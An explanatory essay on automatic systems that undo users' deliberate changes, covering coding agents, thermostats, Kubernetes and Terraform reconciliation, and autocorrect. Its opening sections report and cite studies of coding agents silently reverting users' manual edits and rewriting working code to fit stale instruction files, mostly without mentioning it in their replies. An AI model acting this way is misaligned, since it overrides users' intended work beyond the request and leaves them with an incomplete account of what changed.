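# When AI assistants undo the deliberate actions of their own users

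## What does it mean for a system to undo what its user meant to do?

Many automatic systems keep a record of how things should be and correct whatever differs from it. A thermostat does this with a temperature, and autocorrect does it with a dictionary. People usually want these corrections, but sometimes the system removes a difference that its user made on purpose.

A clear case involves a coding agent, a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Suppose a developer asks one to write a small program that sends files to a server. The agent sets a timeout of 30 seconds, so the program gives up if the server has not answered by then. Her server is slow, so she opens the file and changes the timeout to 90 seconds. Then she asks the agent to add a progress bar. The agent adds a working progress bar and describes it in its reply, but it also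 changes the timeout back to 30 seconds.

Her change to 90 was a *deliberate change*, one the user meant to make, whether or not it was wise. The 30 belongs to the agent's *reference state*, the state a system treats as correct and compares the world with. Reference states vary widely, and this one might be the agent's remembered copy of the file, a habit from its training, or a rule in the project's documentation. Because the agent's reply mentioned the progress bar but not the timeout, this was a *silent reversal*, meaning that the agent undid the user's change without telling her.

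Programmers have reported this. In *Agent reverts my manual edits in between queries*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes asking the agent for code that generates a string, editing the wording by hand, and often losing those edits at the next request. Cursor's team replied that this was a "known issue". Agents have many opportunities to undo users' changes. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public collection of real sessions with coding agents and found that 59% of them contained changes to the code attributed to the user, though this figure does not measure how often those changes were reversed.

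### Slips, mistakes and changes made on purpose

Whether the agent wronged the developer or helped her depends on what she meant to do, and psychologists have long classified human errors by intention. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, James Reason first asks whether the person intended to act. If not, the movement was involuntary and hardly counts as an error. If the person did intend to act but the action did not go as planned, the error was a slip, or a lapse if memory failed. If the action went as planned but missed its goal, the fault probably lay in the plan, and Reason calls this a mistake. In his medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5 has made a slip, while one who adjusts a dose with the wrong formula has made a mistake, even though she wrote the figures she meant to write.

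Donald Norman drew the same distinction earlier, from a collection of roughly 1,000 incidents. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as the performance of an action that the person did not intend, and expressly excludes errors in choosing goals and making decisions. In one of his examples, a man driving to the fish store misses the one turn that differs from his route home and ends up "home, fishless". He knew where the shop was and his plan was fine, but a better-practised routine took over.

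The fish story also shows why slips can be hard to spot from outside, since the driving was competent. Reason puts about 40% of absent-minded slips in this class, in which a person carries out an intact, well-organised sequence of actions that belongs to another activity. An edit can likewise be tidy, valid code and still be a slip.

The timeout example could happen in three ways. In the original, the developer sets the timeout to 90 seconds because the server is slow, and she is right. In the second, she sets it to 90 for the same reason, but the server is fast and the delay comes from a bug in her own program. This is a mistake, because she does what she intends but acts on a false belief. In the third, she makes a slip when she means to edit the line below but deletes the 0 from 30 without noticing, leaving a timeout of 3 seconds.

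The philosopher J. L. Austin found the same boundary in ordinary speech. In a footnote to his 1956 address *A Plea for Excuses*, he tells two stories in which you and I each have a donkey, and they graze in the same field. In the first, I take a dislike to my donkey and decide to shoot it, but the animal I aim at and kill turns out to be yours. In the second, I aim at my own donkey, but the animals move as I fire and I hit yours. Austin asks which of these I did "by accident" and which "by mistake", and he leaves the answer to the reader. Most readers will say that I shot the first donkey by mistake, because I hit the animal I aimed at but was wrong about whose it was, and the second by accident, because I aimed at the right animal but hit another.

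In both of Austin's stories, the neighbour's donkey ends up dead, and its body doesn't show whether it was shot by accident or by mistake. Austin argued that people who use the two words loosely come to agree on which one applies once they hear the story in detail. An automatic system tends to lack that detail, and finds a number in a file that differs from the one it expected.

Austin's pair does not exactly match the psychologists'. Reason's 1990 definition of error, as quoted in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course, excludes failures due to "some chance agency", and donkeys wandering into the line of fire seem to be chance. Strictly, then, the second shooting is an accident, not a slip. The difference hardly matters for a system deciding whether to restore something, since in both cases the person got a result he did not intend and would gladly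 take back. Others doubt that Austin's own distinction always holds. *Shooting a donkey* (Rudrum, 2013) tests it on Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, which opens with a fatal accident that leads to a mistake, and finds that the events both challenge and vindicate Austin.

### Two ways for the system to be wrong

A user's change is either deliberate or a slip, and the system either reverses it or leaves it alone. The system errs in two of the four possible cases, when it reverses a deliberate change and when it leaves a slip alone.

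| | The system reverses the change | The system leaves the change alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate change** | *False correction*: the 90 she chose becomes 30 again | The 90 stays, as she wanted |
| **Slip** | The accidental 3 becomes 30 again, as she would have wanted | *Missed correction*: the accidental 3 stays, and uploads fail |

A false correction reverses or alters a deliberate change as if it were an error, while a missed correction leaves in place a slip that the user would have wanted fixed. Reason describes the same two errors in human perception as false positives and false negatives, and notes that designers often tolerate false positives on the principle that it is better to be safe than sorry. The principle makes sense for an alarm, where a false positive makes someone check needlessly, though Reason adds that false alarms reduce operators' trust. It works poorly for a system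 that acts on what it detects, because a false positive then overrides the user's change.

The lower left cell is the reason people build such systems. Argo CD, a tool for managing software on clusters of computers, can compare what is running with a description in a repository and restore whatever differs. Red Hat's tutorial *Argo CD Self-Healing Capabilities* describes a welcome use, in which someone accidentally runs a command against the wrong resource and the tool reverses the change. The same setting also resets the number of running copies of a program when it differs from the repository, even if an operator raised it on purpose to get through a busy hour. A system that relies only on the comparison can't tell slips from deliberate changes, so it must either reverse both or leave both. To reverse only the slips, it needs some evidence of what the user meant.

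Mistakes belong in the upper row, because the developer who wrongly blames her server still meant to write 90. Putting the 30 back does not correct her false belief, and she will probably change the number again. Telling her about the bug would help. Leaving a mistaken edit alone can also do harm. Tan and colleagues had a simulated user insert plausible but wrong code while an agent was working, then examined the runs in which an agent failed a task that it had solved without the interference. In 63.3% of those runs, the user's conflicting code was still in force at the end. These failures are not missed corrections in the strict sense, because the simulated user presented the edits as her own work, but they are a good reason to avoid a rule of never changing what a user has written. Tan and colleagues hope for agents that neither accept every user edit nor revert it automatically.

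The table leaves out the case where the developer means to change the 30 to 90 but types 900. Leaving the 900 keeps her typo, while restoring the 30 removes the typo but also undoes the change she meant to make. She wants 90, which appears in neither version of the file.

### Three causes that look alike

All the developer can see is that the file reads 30. At least three quite different things could have put it there.

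The agent may have read her 90 and treated it as an error. A Cursor user reports a similar mistake in *Agent trying to do git diff/git status*. The agent had begun to end each task by using Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to files, to list what had changed. The list included edits that the user or another agent had made by hand, and the agent took them for unintended changes and tried to revert them. Such a list shows that a line differs from its earlier version, but not why.

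Alternatively, the agent may never have registered the 90. In that case, it read the file before her edit, kept a *stale copy* (a remembered version that no longer matches the current one), and wrote the whole file out again with a progress bar added. This restored the 30 without the agent ever judging her change. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compared three command-line coding agents and found that the built-in write functions of OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI overwrite edits someone else has made since the file was read, while the one in Anthropic's Claude Code rejects a write based on an out-of-date reading. In all 99 valid runs with real models, the other person's edit survived because the model reread the file or only added to the end of it. That is reassuring about those models, but it means the protection depends on how they behave rather than on the tools.

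A system may also undo a user's action because someone else has told it to restore the old state, as routinely happens on office computers. Microsoft describes a Windows feature, Config Refresh, that returns changed settings to "the value the administrator intended", by default every 90 minutes. An employee may have changed a setting deliberately, but the feature still restores the administrator's choice. An administrator who wants to allow an exception can pause it.

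For coding agents, standing instructions are often kept in an instruction file, a document of project rules that the agent reads at the start of each session. It might contain a rule that all timeouts are 30 seconds, which a colleague wrote a year ago or the developer wrote and forgot. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and the working code followed another, then asked agents to add a feature. In 20 of 80 runs with no guidance on which source to prefer, Codex CLI went beyond adding the feature and rewrote existing code to match the file. Those rewrites removed a median of 198 lines, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of the 20 runs. No real user had edited these projects, and the existing code was meant to represent the work of a team that no longer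 followed its written rules.

These causes can overlap, since an agent that follows an old instruction may well have read the newer code first. Even people who know the tools well can misidentify the cause. In *Claude Code's Silent Git Reset*, Zhang Yao recounts how a programmer's uncommitted work kept vanishing without any message. The programmer blamed Claude Code, and his complaint drew wide attention. The actual cause was a separate tool he had built himself, which reset the same folder to its last recorded state on a timer.

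The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A comment beside the 90 explaining that the server is slow may help if the agent would otherwise take the number for an error. It does not help an agent working from a stale copy of the file, which lacks the comment; that agent has to reread the file before writing. If an instruction prescribes 30, someone has to change the instruction or give the user's edit priority over it. In the Cursor thread about manual edits, Cursor's team says the agent receives a list of the user's edits between requests and an instruction to leave the user's reversals as they are, but sometimes overwrites the edits anyway. If that account is right, giving the agent the information is not enough.

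### Reversing, refusing and warning

Refusing a user's request is different from reversing something she did. If the developer tells the agent to set the timeout to 90 and it declines, she knows at once that the number is still 30 and can change it herself. A warning interferes even less, since the 90 stays and the agent only mentions that the rest of the project uses 30. After a silent reversal, she believes the file contains 90 when it contains 30. She finds out when an upload fails, perhaps weeks later, and she has little reason to suspect a line she remembers fixing.

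Xu and Wu's experiment allows a comparison between warning users and reversing their work, because two agents met the same conflicts and handled the existing code differently. Claude Code named the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs and never rewrote the existing code, which worked. It still favored the old instruction file, CLAUDE.md, which it followed in most of the new code it wrote, and one reply listed the existing modules as the ones that "go against CLAUDE.md". Codex CLI named the conflict in only 2 of its 80 replies. It rewrote existing code 20 times, and in at least 18 of those cases its reply did not mention that the code and the file disagreed.

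Some of those 18 may not have been fully silent. Xu and Wu recorded whether a reply named the conflict, but a reply could leave that out and still list the files the agent had rewritten. Undoing a deliberate change is still a false correction when the agent announces it, but a developer who reads "I also set the timeout back to 30" can restore her setting of 90 before the next upload.

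## Why does a controller push back against the person it serves?

Feedback controllers used simple arithmetic to undo people's actions long before software agents existed. The controller in a thermostat or a car's cruise control measures a quantity, compares it with a setting and acts to reduce the difference.

### The dial and the window

In the notation of Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, r is the setting, y is the measured value, and the error is the difference between them:

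e = r − y

A common kind of controller calculates its output u from the present error and from the sum of past errors:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt

Kp and Ki are constants that set how strongly the controller reacts to each. A fuller version, the PID controller, adds a third term for how fast the error is changing. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 11,000 industrial controllers, in which 97% of those that held a quantity at a setting used PID.

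Suppose a room's thermostat is set to 20 °C. Without heating, the room would settle at 16 °C, and each 10% of the heater's power warms it by 1 °C, so holding it at 20 °C takes 40% power. Let Kp be 20% power per degree and Ki be 10% power per degree-hour, where a degree-hour is an error of one degree lasting one hour. When the room is at 18 °C, the error is 2 °C and the first term is 40% power.

The first term can't hold the room at 20 °C by itself. The error there is zero, so this term would call for no heat, and the room would cool until it settled at about 18.7 °C, where the heat called for matches the heat lost. The second term closes that gap by growing for as long as the room is too cold. The textbook chapter *PID Control* says that a positive error keeps raising the output "no matter how small the error is". Once the room holds steady at 20 °C, the second term supplies the whole 40%.

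Now suppose the person in the room turns the dial up to 22 °C. The error becomes positive, the heater works harder, and the room settles at 22 °C with the heater at 60%. Suppose instead that she finds the room stuffy, leaves the dial at 20 °C and opens a window, which would cool the room by 2 °C if the heater's power stayed the same. The temperature falls, the error becomes positive, and the heater works harder until the room is back at 20 °C, again with the heater at 60%. The controller responded to a positive error in the same way both times, but the second time it took away the cooling she wanted.

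When she turns the dial, she changes r, but when she opens the window, she changes y. The controller acts to remove any gap between y and r, whatever caused it, and its readings are the same whether she or the wind opened the window. A robot arm holding a position resists a push for the same reason.

*PID Control* includes an equation that links the two effects for a controller with only the first term. It depends on the loop gain L, which is the strength of the controller's reaction multiplied by the strength of the room's response. Turning the dial moves the room by L/(1 + L) of the requested change, and opening the window has 1/(1 + L) of the effect it would have without a controller. In the example, L is 2, so the room makes two-thirds of the requested change and the window has one-third of its full effect. If L is 9, the shares are 90% and 10%. The shares always add up to one, so a designer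 who makes this simple loop follow the dial more closely also makes it cancel more of the window's effect. With the second term included, the dial produces the full requested change and the window has no effect once the room has settled.

The equation also shows a way around the controller. A sensor error affects the room's temperature just as turning the dial does, but in the opposite direction. If a lamp beside the thermostat makes it read 2 °C too high, the room ends up 2 °C cooler.

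### Switching the heater off by hand

She can also bypass the controller by switching the heater off at the wall. Suppose she does this for three hours and leaves the thermostat running. For simplicity, assume the room stays at 16 °C, 4 °C below the setting. The controller keeps adding up an error that it cannot reduce, and the sum grows by 4 × 3 = 12 degree-hours. At 10% per degree-hour, this raises the second term from 40% to 160%. The first term adds another 80%, so when she switches the heater back on, the controller calls for 240% of the heater's power, and the heater runs at its maximum of 100%.

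Full power makes sense while the room is cold. When the room reaches 20 °C, the error is zero, but the second term is still about 170% because the sum kept growing during the warm-up. The sum falls only when the room is above 20 °C, so the room has to become too warm. In this example, the temperature peaks at about 23.5 °C and stays more than a degree too high for about four and a half hours. The heater can't settle at 40% until the sum is back where it started, so every degree-hour below the setting has to be matched by one above it. Engineers call this *integral wind-up*.

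The process control consultant F. Greg Shinskey describes a very similar problem from industry in Control Global's *The power of external-reset feedback* (2006). Operators filled a reactor with cold material while its temperature controller was running and a valve blocked the steam. When they opened the valve, the controller kept the steam at full flow until the temperature had passed its setting. Shinskey calls the overshoot unacceptable and says it could ruin the product if the reaction gave off heat.

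Wind-up can happen without a human override. Åström and Murray simulate a car on cruise control that meets a hill too steep for its engine. The car regains its set speed after 20 seconds, but the controller is still commanding more than full throttle, so the car goes too fast and needs another 15 seconds to settle. Simple thermostats avoid the problem because they keep no sum of past errors. *Design of a Comfortable Home HVAC Thermostat* describes conventional "two-point" control as just switching the equipment at a lower and an upper temperature.

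The usual remedy is *anti-windup*, which stops the sum from growing when the controller's output has no effect. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes an industrial controller that freezes the sum whenever its output reaches a limit. In the heater example, freezing the sum cuts the overshoot from about 3.5 °C to 0.2 °C. The patent *Thermostat with means for disabling PID control* describes a similar approach for a home thermostat, which turns its PID controller off while the house warms up in the morning, runs the heater at full power until the temperature is close to the setting, and then resets the sum to a new starting value.

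A controller that checks only its own output can still fail to detect that someone has switched the heater off. If the room had been 1 °C below the setting, the output would have started at 60% and taken four hours to reach its limit, and the sum of errors would have grown throughout the three hours she had the heater off. Shinskey prefers to feed the measured state of the equipment, such as the actual position of a valve, back to the controller, so that it stops adding up errors when the equipment doesn't follow its output. The controller still has no information about why the equipment didn't follow or what the person wanted.

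### Handing control back

That missing information matters when a person returns control to the machine. Engineers aim for *bumpless transfer*, a handover without a sudden jump. While she sets the heater's power by hand, the controller keeps adjusting its sum so that its output equals hers. When automatic control resumes, it starts from the power she was using. The tutorial *04.03 PID Control with Bumpless Transfer* also makes the setting follow the measured value. Drivers do this when they reach the speed they want and press the cruise control's "set" button. The engineer Brian Hrankowsky, in a question published by ISA Interchange, says 99% of the people in his plants use the term in a sense that includes this step.

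A user's manual change lasts only if the thermostat's setting follows it. Suppose a user warms the room to 22 °C by hand while the thermostat is set to 20 °C, and then switches back to automatic. If the controller has matched only the heater's power, the power doesn't jump at the switch, but the room drifts back to 20 °C over the next few hours. If the setting has followed the temperature, the room stays at 22 °C.

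The same step would be a bad idea after her three hours without heat, because the thermostat would adopt 16 °C as its new setting. *Control System Applications* (2018), in a passage excerpted by Taylor & Francis, warns against it for a controller that regulates acidity in a stream of liquid. When the feed pump stops, the controller should switch to manual mode to avoid wind-up. When the pump restarts, the controller should resume with its last automatic output and its setting unchanged. The acidity during a stoppage is a side effect that nobody chose. So the right handover depends on whether the person intended the present state, which the measurement alone can't show.

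### How long a new setting lasts

Turning the dial works because it changes r. In many homes, though, r comes from a schedule, and a change at the dial lasts only until the schedule next takes over. In a typical schedule from the thermostat patent, the house warms up from 5 a.m., cools after everyone leaves at 9 a.m., warms again from 3 p.m. and drops to about 60 °F at 10 p.m. If someone has guests and turns the heating up to 70 °F at 9:30 p.m., the thermostat needs a rule for what to do at 10.

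Programmable thermostats commonly let the user choose how long a change lasts. A *temporary hold* keeps the new temperature until the next scheduled change, so the guests get half an hour of warmth. A *permanent hold* keeps it until someone cancels it, and a separate button returns the thermostat to the schedule at once. The user therefore decides what her turn of the dial means. If she picks the wrong hold, the thermostat can make either of the errors described earlier. A temporary hold may undo a change that she meant to last all night, and a permanent hold that she forgets about may heat an empty house for a week.

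The Nest, which went on sale in 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It built a schedule from the temperature changes people made, rather than relying on them to program one, and kept adapting it. To study how this worked in practice, Yang and Newman (2013, *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*) interviewed 23 people from 19 households in 2012. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks, recording their comings and goings, their changes to the thermostat and their reactions to it.

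Most participants liked the device overall, especially its display and the phone app. Nine people said its learning feature remembered their settings well enough, while eight said it did not work well. People with regular routines tended to be in the first group. Those who adjusted the temperature as circumstances changed had more trouble, because the thermostat recorded the new temperature but not the reason for it.

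One man had turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting and disliked the heat. The change should have expired when she left, but his Nest thermostat learned it as a habit. He described its reasoning as "Okay, you're going to want to do this every day." He had been satisfied with the thermostat in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it. Another participant complained that the Nest changed the temperature back too soon. This person called it "arrogant" and wanted a setting of 75 °F to last at least for that night. The two users needed different rules for how long a change should last.

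Some people tried to control what the thermostat learned from. One user found that a week of playing with the dial had produced a schedule that was "all over the map", so he erased it and limited himself to three changes a day. He later deleted the temporary changes that the Nest had stored. It then stopped learning his settings altogether, and he never found out why. Another user programmed the schedule by hand because he did not want the Nest to learn from changes made by his family, who he thought set the temperature too high or too low.

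Yang and Newman doubt that more sensors or better models would solve the problem, since some behaviour is too irregular to predict. They propose *exception flagging*, in which the thermostat learns from every change except those the user marks as exceptions. But they note that people may not know at the time whether a change is exceptional. Someone who turns the heating up on a cold evening may not yet know whether they will want the same tomorrow.

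The study can't show how often learning thermostats misread their users. The sample was small, 18 of the 19 people in charge of the thermostats were men, and most participants were well off and keen on technology. The researchers recruited some participants from people who had posted publicly about their Nest, and they studied its first version. The interviews do show how the errors arise, and these enthusiasts should have been better able than most people to work around them.

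A learned schedule can also change without any action by the user. Nest Labs' *Seasonal Savings* (2013) describes a feature that shifts the scheduled temperatures over several weeks so that the schedule uses 5–10% less heating and cooling on average. Users can change the schedule back at any time, although a gradual shift is easy to miss. Some utilities go further and adjust their customers' thermostats directly.

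### The same loop in software

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on clusters of computers, works on the same principle. Kubernetes' *Controllers* introduces the principle with the example of a room thermostat. A user describes a desired state, such as three running copies of a program, and controllers repeatedly compare it with the current state and act to make them match. Programmers call this process *reconciliation*. If a copy crashes, for example, a controller starts another.

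Argo CD, the tool that resets a cluster to match its repository, adds its own control loop. Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy* explains that this correction is off by default, and that with the "self-heal" option on, the tool reverses a manual change after a default wait of five seconds. The operator who raised the number of copies for a busy hour is then like the person at the window. To make her change last, she has to edit the repository, the equivalent of the dial. While automatic synchronisation is on, she also can't use the tool's rollback function to return to an earlier version.

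HashiCorp's Terraform sets up servers and other cloud resources from a written configuration. Its *lifecycle reference* explains that it too treats differences from that configuration as things to remove. In normal use, though, it acts only when someone runs it, and it then lists the planned changes and waits for the user to type "yes". A user who reads the list can prevent a reversal.

In HashiCorp's tutorial *Manage resource drift*, the reader creates a server with Terraform and then changes its firewall rules by hand to allow web traffic. The new rules replace the old ones, so the change also cuts off the connection that administrators use to log in. An ordinary Terraform run would try to revert the manual change, which would restore the login but block web traffic again. A "refresh-only" run instead shows the difference and, if the user agrees, updates Terraform's record of what exists.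 That record is separate from the configuration, so a later ordinary run could still revert the change. As with the developer who typed 900 when she meant 90, neither the old version nor the edited one was what the user needed, so the tutorial puts both sets of rules into the configuration.

Terraform has an option called `ignore_changes` for settings that something else is supposed to change. The user lists attributes, such as the labels on a server, and Terraform applies the configured values when it creates the server but leaves those attributes alone afterwards. HashiCorp's *The lifecycle Meta-Argument*, an older version of the documentation, says that Terraform would otherwise try to "fix" such outside changes (the quotation marks are HashiCorp's). The option works well when the user knows in advance which settings other people or programs will change. However, Terraform ignores every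 change to a listed attribute, including accidental ones.

### Recording who set what

Kubernetes has a more precise method, which records who set each value. Its *Server-Side Apply* page describes how users and programs submit only the fields they care about, along with an identifying name. The server stores that name beside each field as its *manager*. By the project's definition, a field's manager "relies on and expects the value of the field not to change".

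Suppose a configuration file specifies three copies of a program, and an operator raises the number to six with a separate command. If a colleague later submits the unchanged file using server-side apply, the server rejects the request and reports a conflict, because the file would change a field that someone else now manages. The colleague can then force his value through and become the field's only manager, remove the field from his file and leave it to the operator, or change his file to six and share management of the field with her.

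The server records that the operator set the field and he did not, which is enough to stop him from overwriting it unawares. It does not need to determine whether she meant to set six copies. The older method, client-side apply, left him with the stale copy problem from the timeout example: his file could hold values that other people had since replaced, and he had no way of knowing whether his next submission would overwrite their work.

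An ownership record does not show whether a value was entered by mistake. If the operator had typed 60 instead of 6, the server would protect the 60 in the same way. The conflict at least brings the number to her colleague's attention, and he can ask her about it, whereas a thermostat can't ask anyone about an open window.

The protection also has gaps. It covers only changes submitted through server-side apply, while an ordinary update replaces the value without a conflict and takes over the field. Manager names can also fail to distinguish between users. Kubernetes' command-line tool, kubectl, uses the manager name "kubectl" unless the user chooses another, so two colleagues who apply files with the default name count as one manager and get no warning when one overwrites the other's changes.

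Another weakness is that changes can be forced through despite a conflict. In a Kubernetes blog post (2022), a developer complains that kubectl either stops at a conflict or forces every field through "without showing any mercy", although the underlying system can resolve conflicts field by field. Kubernetes strongly recommends that automatic controllers always force changes to the objects they own and manage, since they may have no way to resolve a conflict. A program that follows this advice is therefore more likely than the operator's colleague to overwrite her setting of six copies.

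A person can also hand ownership to a controller on purpose. Suppose a line in the operator's file sets the number of copies to three, and she wants an autoscaler, a controller that adjusts this number to the load, to take over. If she deletes the line too early, nobody manages the field, and the server resets it to the default of one copy, which could overload a busy service. She can simply leave the line in place until the autoscaler has changed the number and she gets a conflict. The conflict means that the field has a new manager, so she can safely delete the line.

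## Why do autocorrect and code formatters overrule what people typed?

A spelling corrector estimates what a person meant to type by comparing possible words and picking the most probable. It still replaces names, slang and dialect words that people typed on purpose, and this can happen even when its probabilities are accurate for the average user.

### Picking the most probable word

Engineers often treat typing as a *noisy channel*. The typist has a word in mind, but a mistake such as a badly aimed thumb may change some of its letters before they reach the screen. The corrector has to infer the intended word from the letters that appear. *LipSpell* (2026) credits Church and Gale with putting spelling correction in this form in 1991. It also cites a 1964 finding that more than 80% of typing errors consist of one missing, extra or wrong letter, or two neighbouring letters swapped. A corrector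 can therefore usually limit its search to words very close to what the person typed.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the person meant a word w:

P(w | typed) = P(typed | w) · P(w) / P(typed)

The *prior*, P(w), measures how often people write w. The *likelihood*, P(typed | w), is the chance that someone who means w types exactly these letters. P(typed) is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect their ranking, so the corrector picks the word w that maximises P(typed | w) · P(w).

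Suppose a user has a colleague whose surname is Thon, and she types it correctly in a message. To keep the sums short, assume that only two words are in the running, with these made-up but plausible figures:

| Word she might mean | How often people write it | Chance that it comes out as "Thon" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thon | 10⁻⁷ | 0.95 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| then | 2 × 10⁻³ | 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

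People who mean "Thon" nearly always type it correctly, while only one in a thousand attempts at "then" comes out as "Thon". But people write "then" 20,000 times as often, so the probability that someone who typed "Thon" meant it is about 4.5%, and the corrector changes it to "then".

If the figures are accurate, changing "thon" to "then" is a good bet, because about 95 of every 100 times somebody types "thon", they meant "then". But the other five are concentrated among the few people who know someone called Thon, and the corrector will make the same mistake in message after message.

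A prior based on the user's own writing fixes this. If the keyboard's record of that writing raises the prior for "Thon" to 10⁻⁵, or one word in 100,000, the probability that the user meant the name rises to about 83%, and it stays. The name becomes the more likely reading once its prior passes roughly one word in 475,000, so for a frequent texter a handful of uses would be enough. In the terms used for thermostats, the word frequencies are the corrector's reference state, and adding a name to the personal dictionary changes that state, as turning the dial does.

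Some correctors choose only from the words in a dictionary, as in the version of the rule that *How Difficult is it to Develop a Perfect Spell-checker?* sets out. If a name such as "Thon" isn't in the dictionary, the corrector can't choose it, however carefully the user typed it.

Correctors that also look for slips among correctly spelled words, such as "form" for "from", have to allow for the possibility that the typist meant the word. *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (2014) does this with α, the probability that the typist types a word correctly. The 0.95 in the example serves the same purpose. α is the same for every word, so the model can't account for people possibly taking more care over a colleague's name than over "then".

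The rule can also go wrong when the person really has made a typo. *Context-sensitive Spelling Correction Using Google Web 1T 5-Gram Information* (2012) describes an early experiment by Kernighan, Church and Gale in which the typist meant "actress" but typed "acress", and the model changed it to "acres".

### Letting the typist show that she is sure

The result depends on both the prior and how likely each intended word was to come out as typed. If the chance of "then" coming out as "Thon" were one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, the name would again get 83%, even with the same prior. So a typist could also protect an unusual word by showing that she hit the keys she was aiming for.

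In *Uncertain Text Entry on Mobile Devices* (2014), Weir, Pohl and colleagues built a keyboard that let her do this. They began with an ordinary corrector that combined a model of each user's aim with a language model, and tested it on ten people who typed without a backspace key. Typing on glass is very error-prone without such help, and the corrector lowered the share of wrong characters by 4.9 percentage points when people sat and 7.6 points when they walked, compared with the keys they had literally hit. A leading commercial keyboard also did much better than no correction.

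The language model's blind spots come from how its training text was filtered. The text came from 778 million tweets, but included only sentences in which every word appeared on a list of 330,000 words. This is a sensible way to remove typing errors, but it also removes any sentence containing a surname, new slang term or dialect spelling that isn't on the list. A model that considers the preceding words will do better in some places, since a surname is much more likely than "then" after "Dear Mr", but it won't help a user whose whole sentence is in a dialect that the training text left out.

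Weir and colleagues call the result "the autocorrect trap". To test whether people can predict it, they showed 28 people 20 phrases, some containing names, slang or borrowed expressions, and asked whether a phone would change each one. The researchers then typed the phrases into three phones to check. People were good at recognising the phrases the phones would change, but less good at recognising the phrases the phones would leave alone, because they expected more changes than the phones made.

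Since users can often foresee a false correction, the researchers let them prevent it by pressing harder. Their system models each touch as a bell curve around the point of contact, whose width is a constant divided by the pressure. A light touch spreads the probability over neighbouring keys, so the language model can choose among them. Doubling the pressure halves the width and concentrates the probability on the key under the finger.

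Sixteen people then copied 40 text messages each. Half of the messages contained at least one word missing from Android's English dictionary, as did 78% of the 5,733 messages in the filtered collection. People whose keyboards took pressure into account had to retype 10.86% of their words, compared with 19.48% for people using a fixed setting. They also typed faster, at 19.23 words per minute versus 15.42.

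These effects are large, but the experiment was small and each person tried only one version of the keyboard. The "phone" was a pressure-sensitive touchpad with a printed keyboard glued to it. The paper also gives two figures for the width of the curve at ordinary pressure, half a key in one place and a whole key in another. If half a key is right, the pressure group's normal touches already counted as more certain than the other group's, and some of the gain may have come from weaker correction in general. Separate work in Arif's doctoral thesis (2014) also supports using pressure. People could reject the keyboard's prediction by pressing harder, which made them 9% faster and cut errors by 25% on text in which one word in ten was missing from the dictionary.

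### What autocorrect saves and what it costs

False corrections are hard to count in everyday messages because only the writer knows what she meant. Researchers therefore ask people to copy sentences. The researchers then know the intended text, and any departure from it is an error by the person or the keyboard.

Palin, Feit and colleagues (2019) ran the largest such study, *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, with 37,370 volunteers on a typing-test website. Each person copied 15 sentences on their own phone with whatever aids they normally used. Those who used only autocorrect averaged 43.4 words per minute, and those who used no aids averaged 34.8.

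The gap of almost nine words per minute doesn't show that autocorrect made people faster. Good typists may be more likely to leave it on, since they can type quickly and let it fix their mistakes. In a subsample of 1,475 Americans matched to the national population by age, sex and type of phone, the gap shrank to 3.5 words per minute (46.1 against 42.6) and was no longer statistically significant. The test sentences also had few unusual words, which gave autocorrect little opportunity to make false corrections. Between 0.8% and 2.2% of the words in the source collections were missing from a standard vocabulary, whereas Palin and colleagues cite more than 20% for Twitter.

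*The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed* (Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze, 2020) examined the corrections themselves. Participants turned off their phone's own typing aids and used a web page with a built-in corrector, which recorded every change it made. In the data from 150 people, who each copied 30 short phrases, the corrector made 1,238 corrections, 93% of which were right. It mostly changed "yo" and "ypu" to "you", and "tge" to "the".

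The other 7%, or about 87 cases, often involved names, such as Diane, Omaha and Gallup. In roughly half of the wrong corrections, the original typing was closer to the target than the replacement was. People took 5.5 seconds on average to repair a wrong correction. When they made their own errors, they spent 2.7 seconds per phrase fixing them.

In 36% of the wrong corrections, the person either didn't notice the change or left it in the text. These people were copying strangers' emails for a dollar, so they had less reason to care about a misspelled "Diane" than someone writing to her would. But they also had the correct text in front of them, unlike someone composing a message.

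Overall, Alharbi and colleagues found that autocorrect had no significant effect on typing speed. (Their printed test statistic, 5.15, doesn't fit their p-value of 0.61, but 0.515 would, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.) Their crude corrector replaced any unlisted word with a similar word from a list of 40,000, much as slightly older Android phones do. Newer keyboards should do better on names they have learned, so the 7% is a poor guide to a current phone's error rate. The time it takes to notice and repair a false correction probably depends less on the corrector's quality than the error rate does.

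### Getting the typed word back

Keyboard makers have made wrong corrections easier to undo. *A Smart-Restorable Backspace to Facilitate Text Entry Error Correction* (Arif, Stuerzlinger and colleagues, 2015) reported that almost all predictive keyboards at the time let users restore what they had typed by pressing backspace immediately after a correction. In Alharbi's experiment, people undid 30% of the wrong corrections this way. The keyboard must then avoid making the same correction again when the user presses the space bar. To prevent what they call "infinite correction loops", Weir and colleagues switched autocorrect off for the rest of a word once the user had deleted part of it. In effect, they took the user's second attempt as evidence that she meant what she typed.

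The shortcut works only immediately after the correction. A user who notices the false correction ten words later has to move the cursor back or delete everything she has written since. Arif and colleagues designed a backspace for this situation. The first three taps delete one character each, as usual. On the fourth, the keyboard jumps back to the last misspelled word and deletes everything from the first wrong letter onwards. It keeps a copy of the deleted text, and once the user has fixed the word and begun to retype what followed, it offers to restore the rest.

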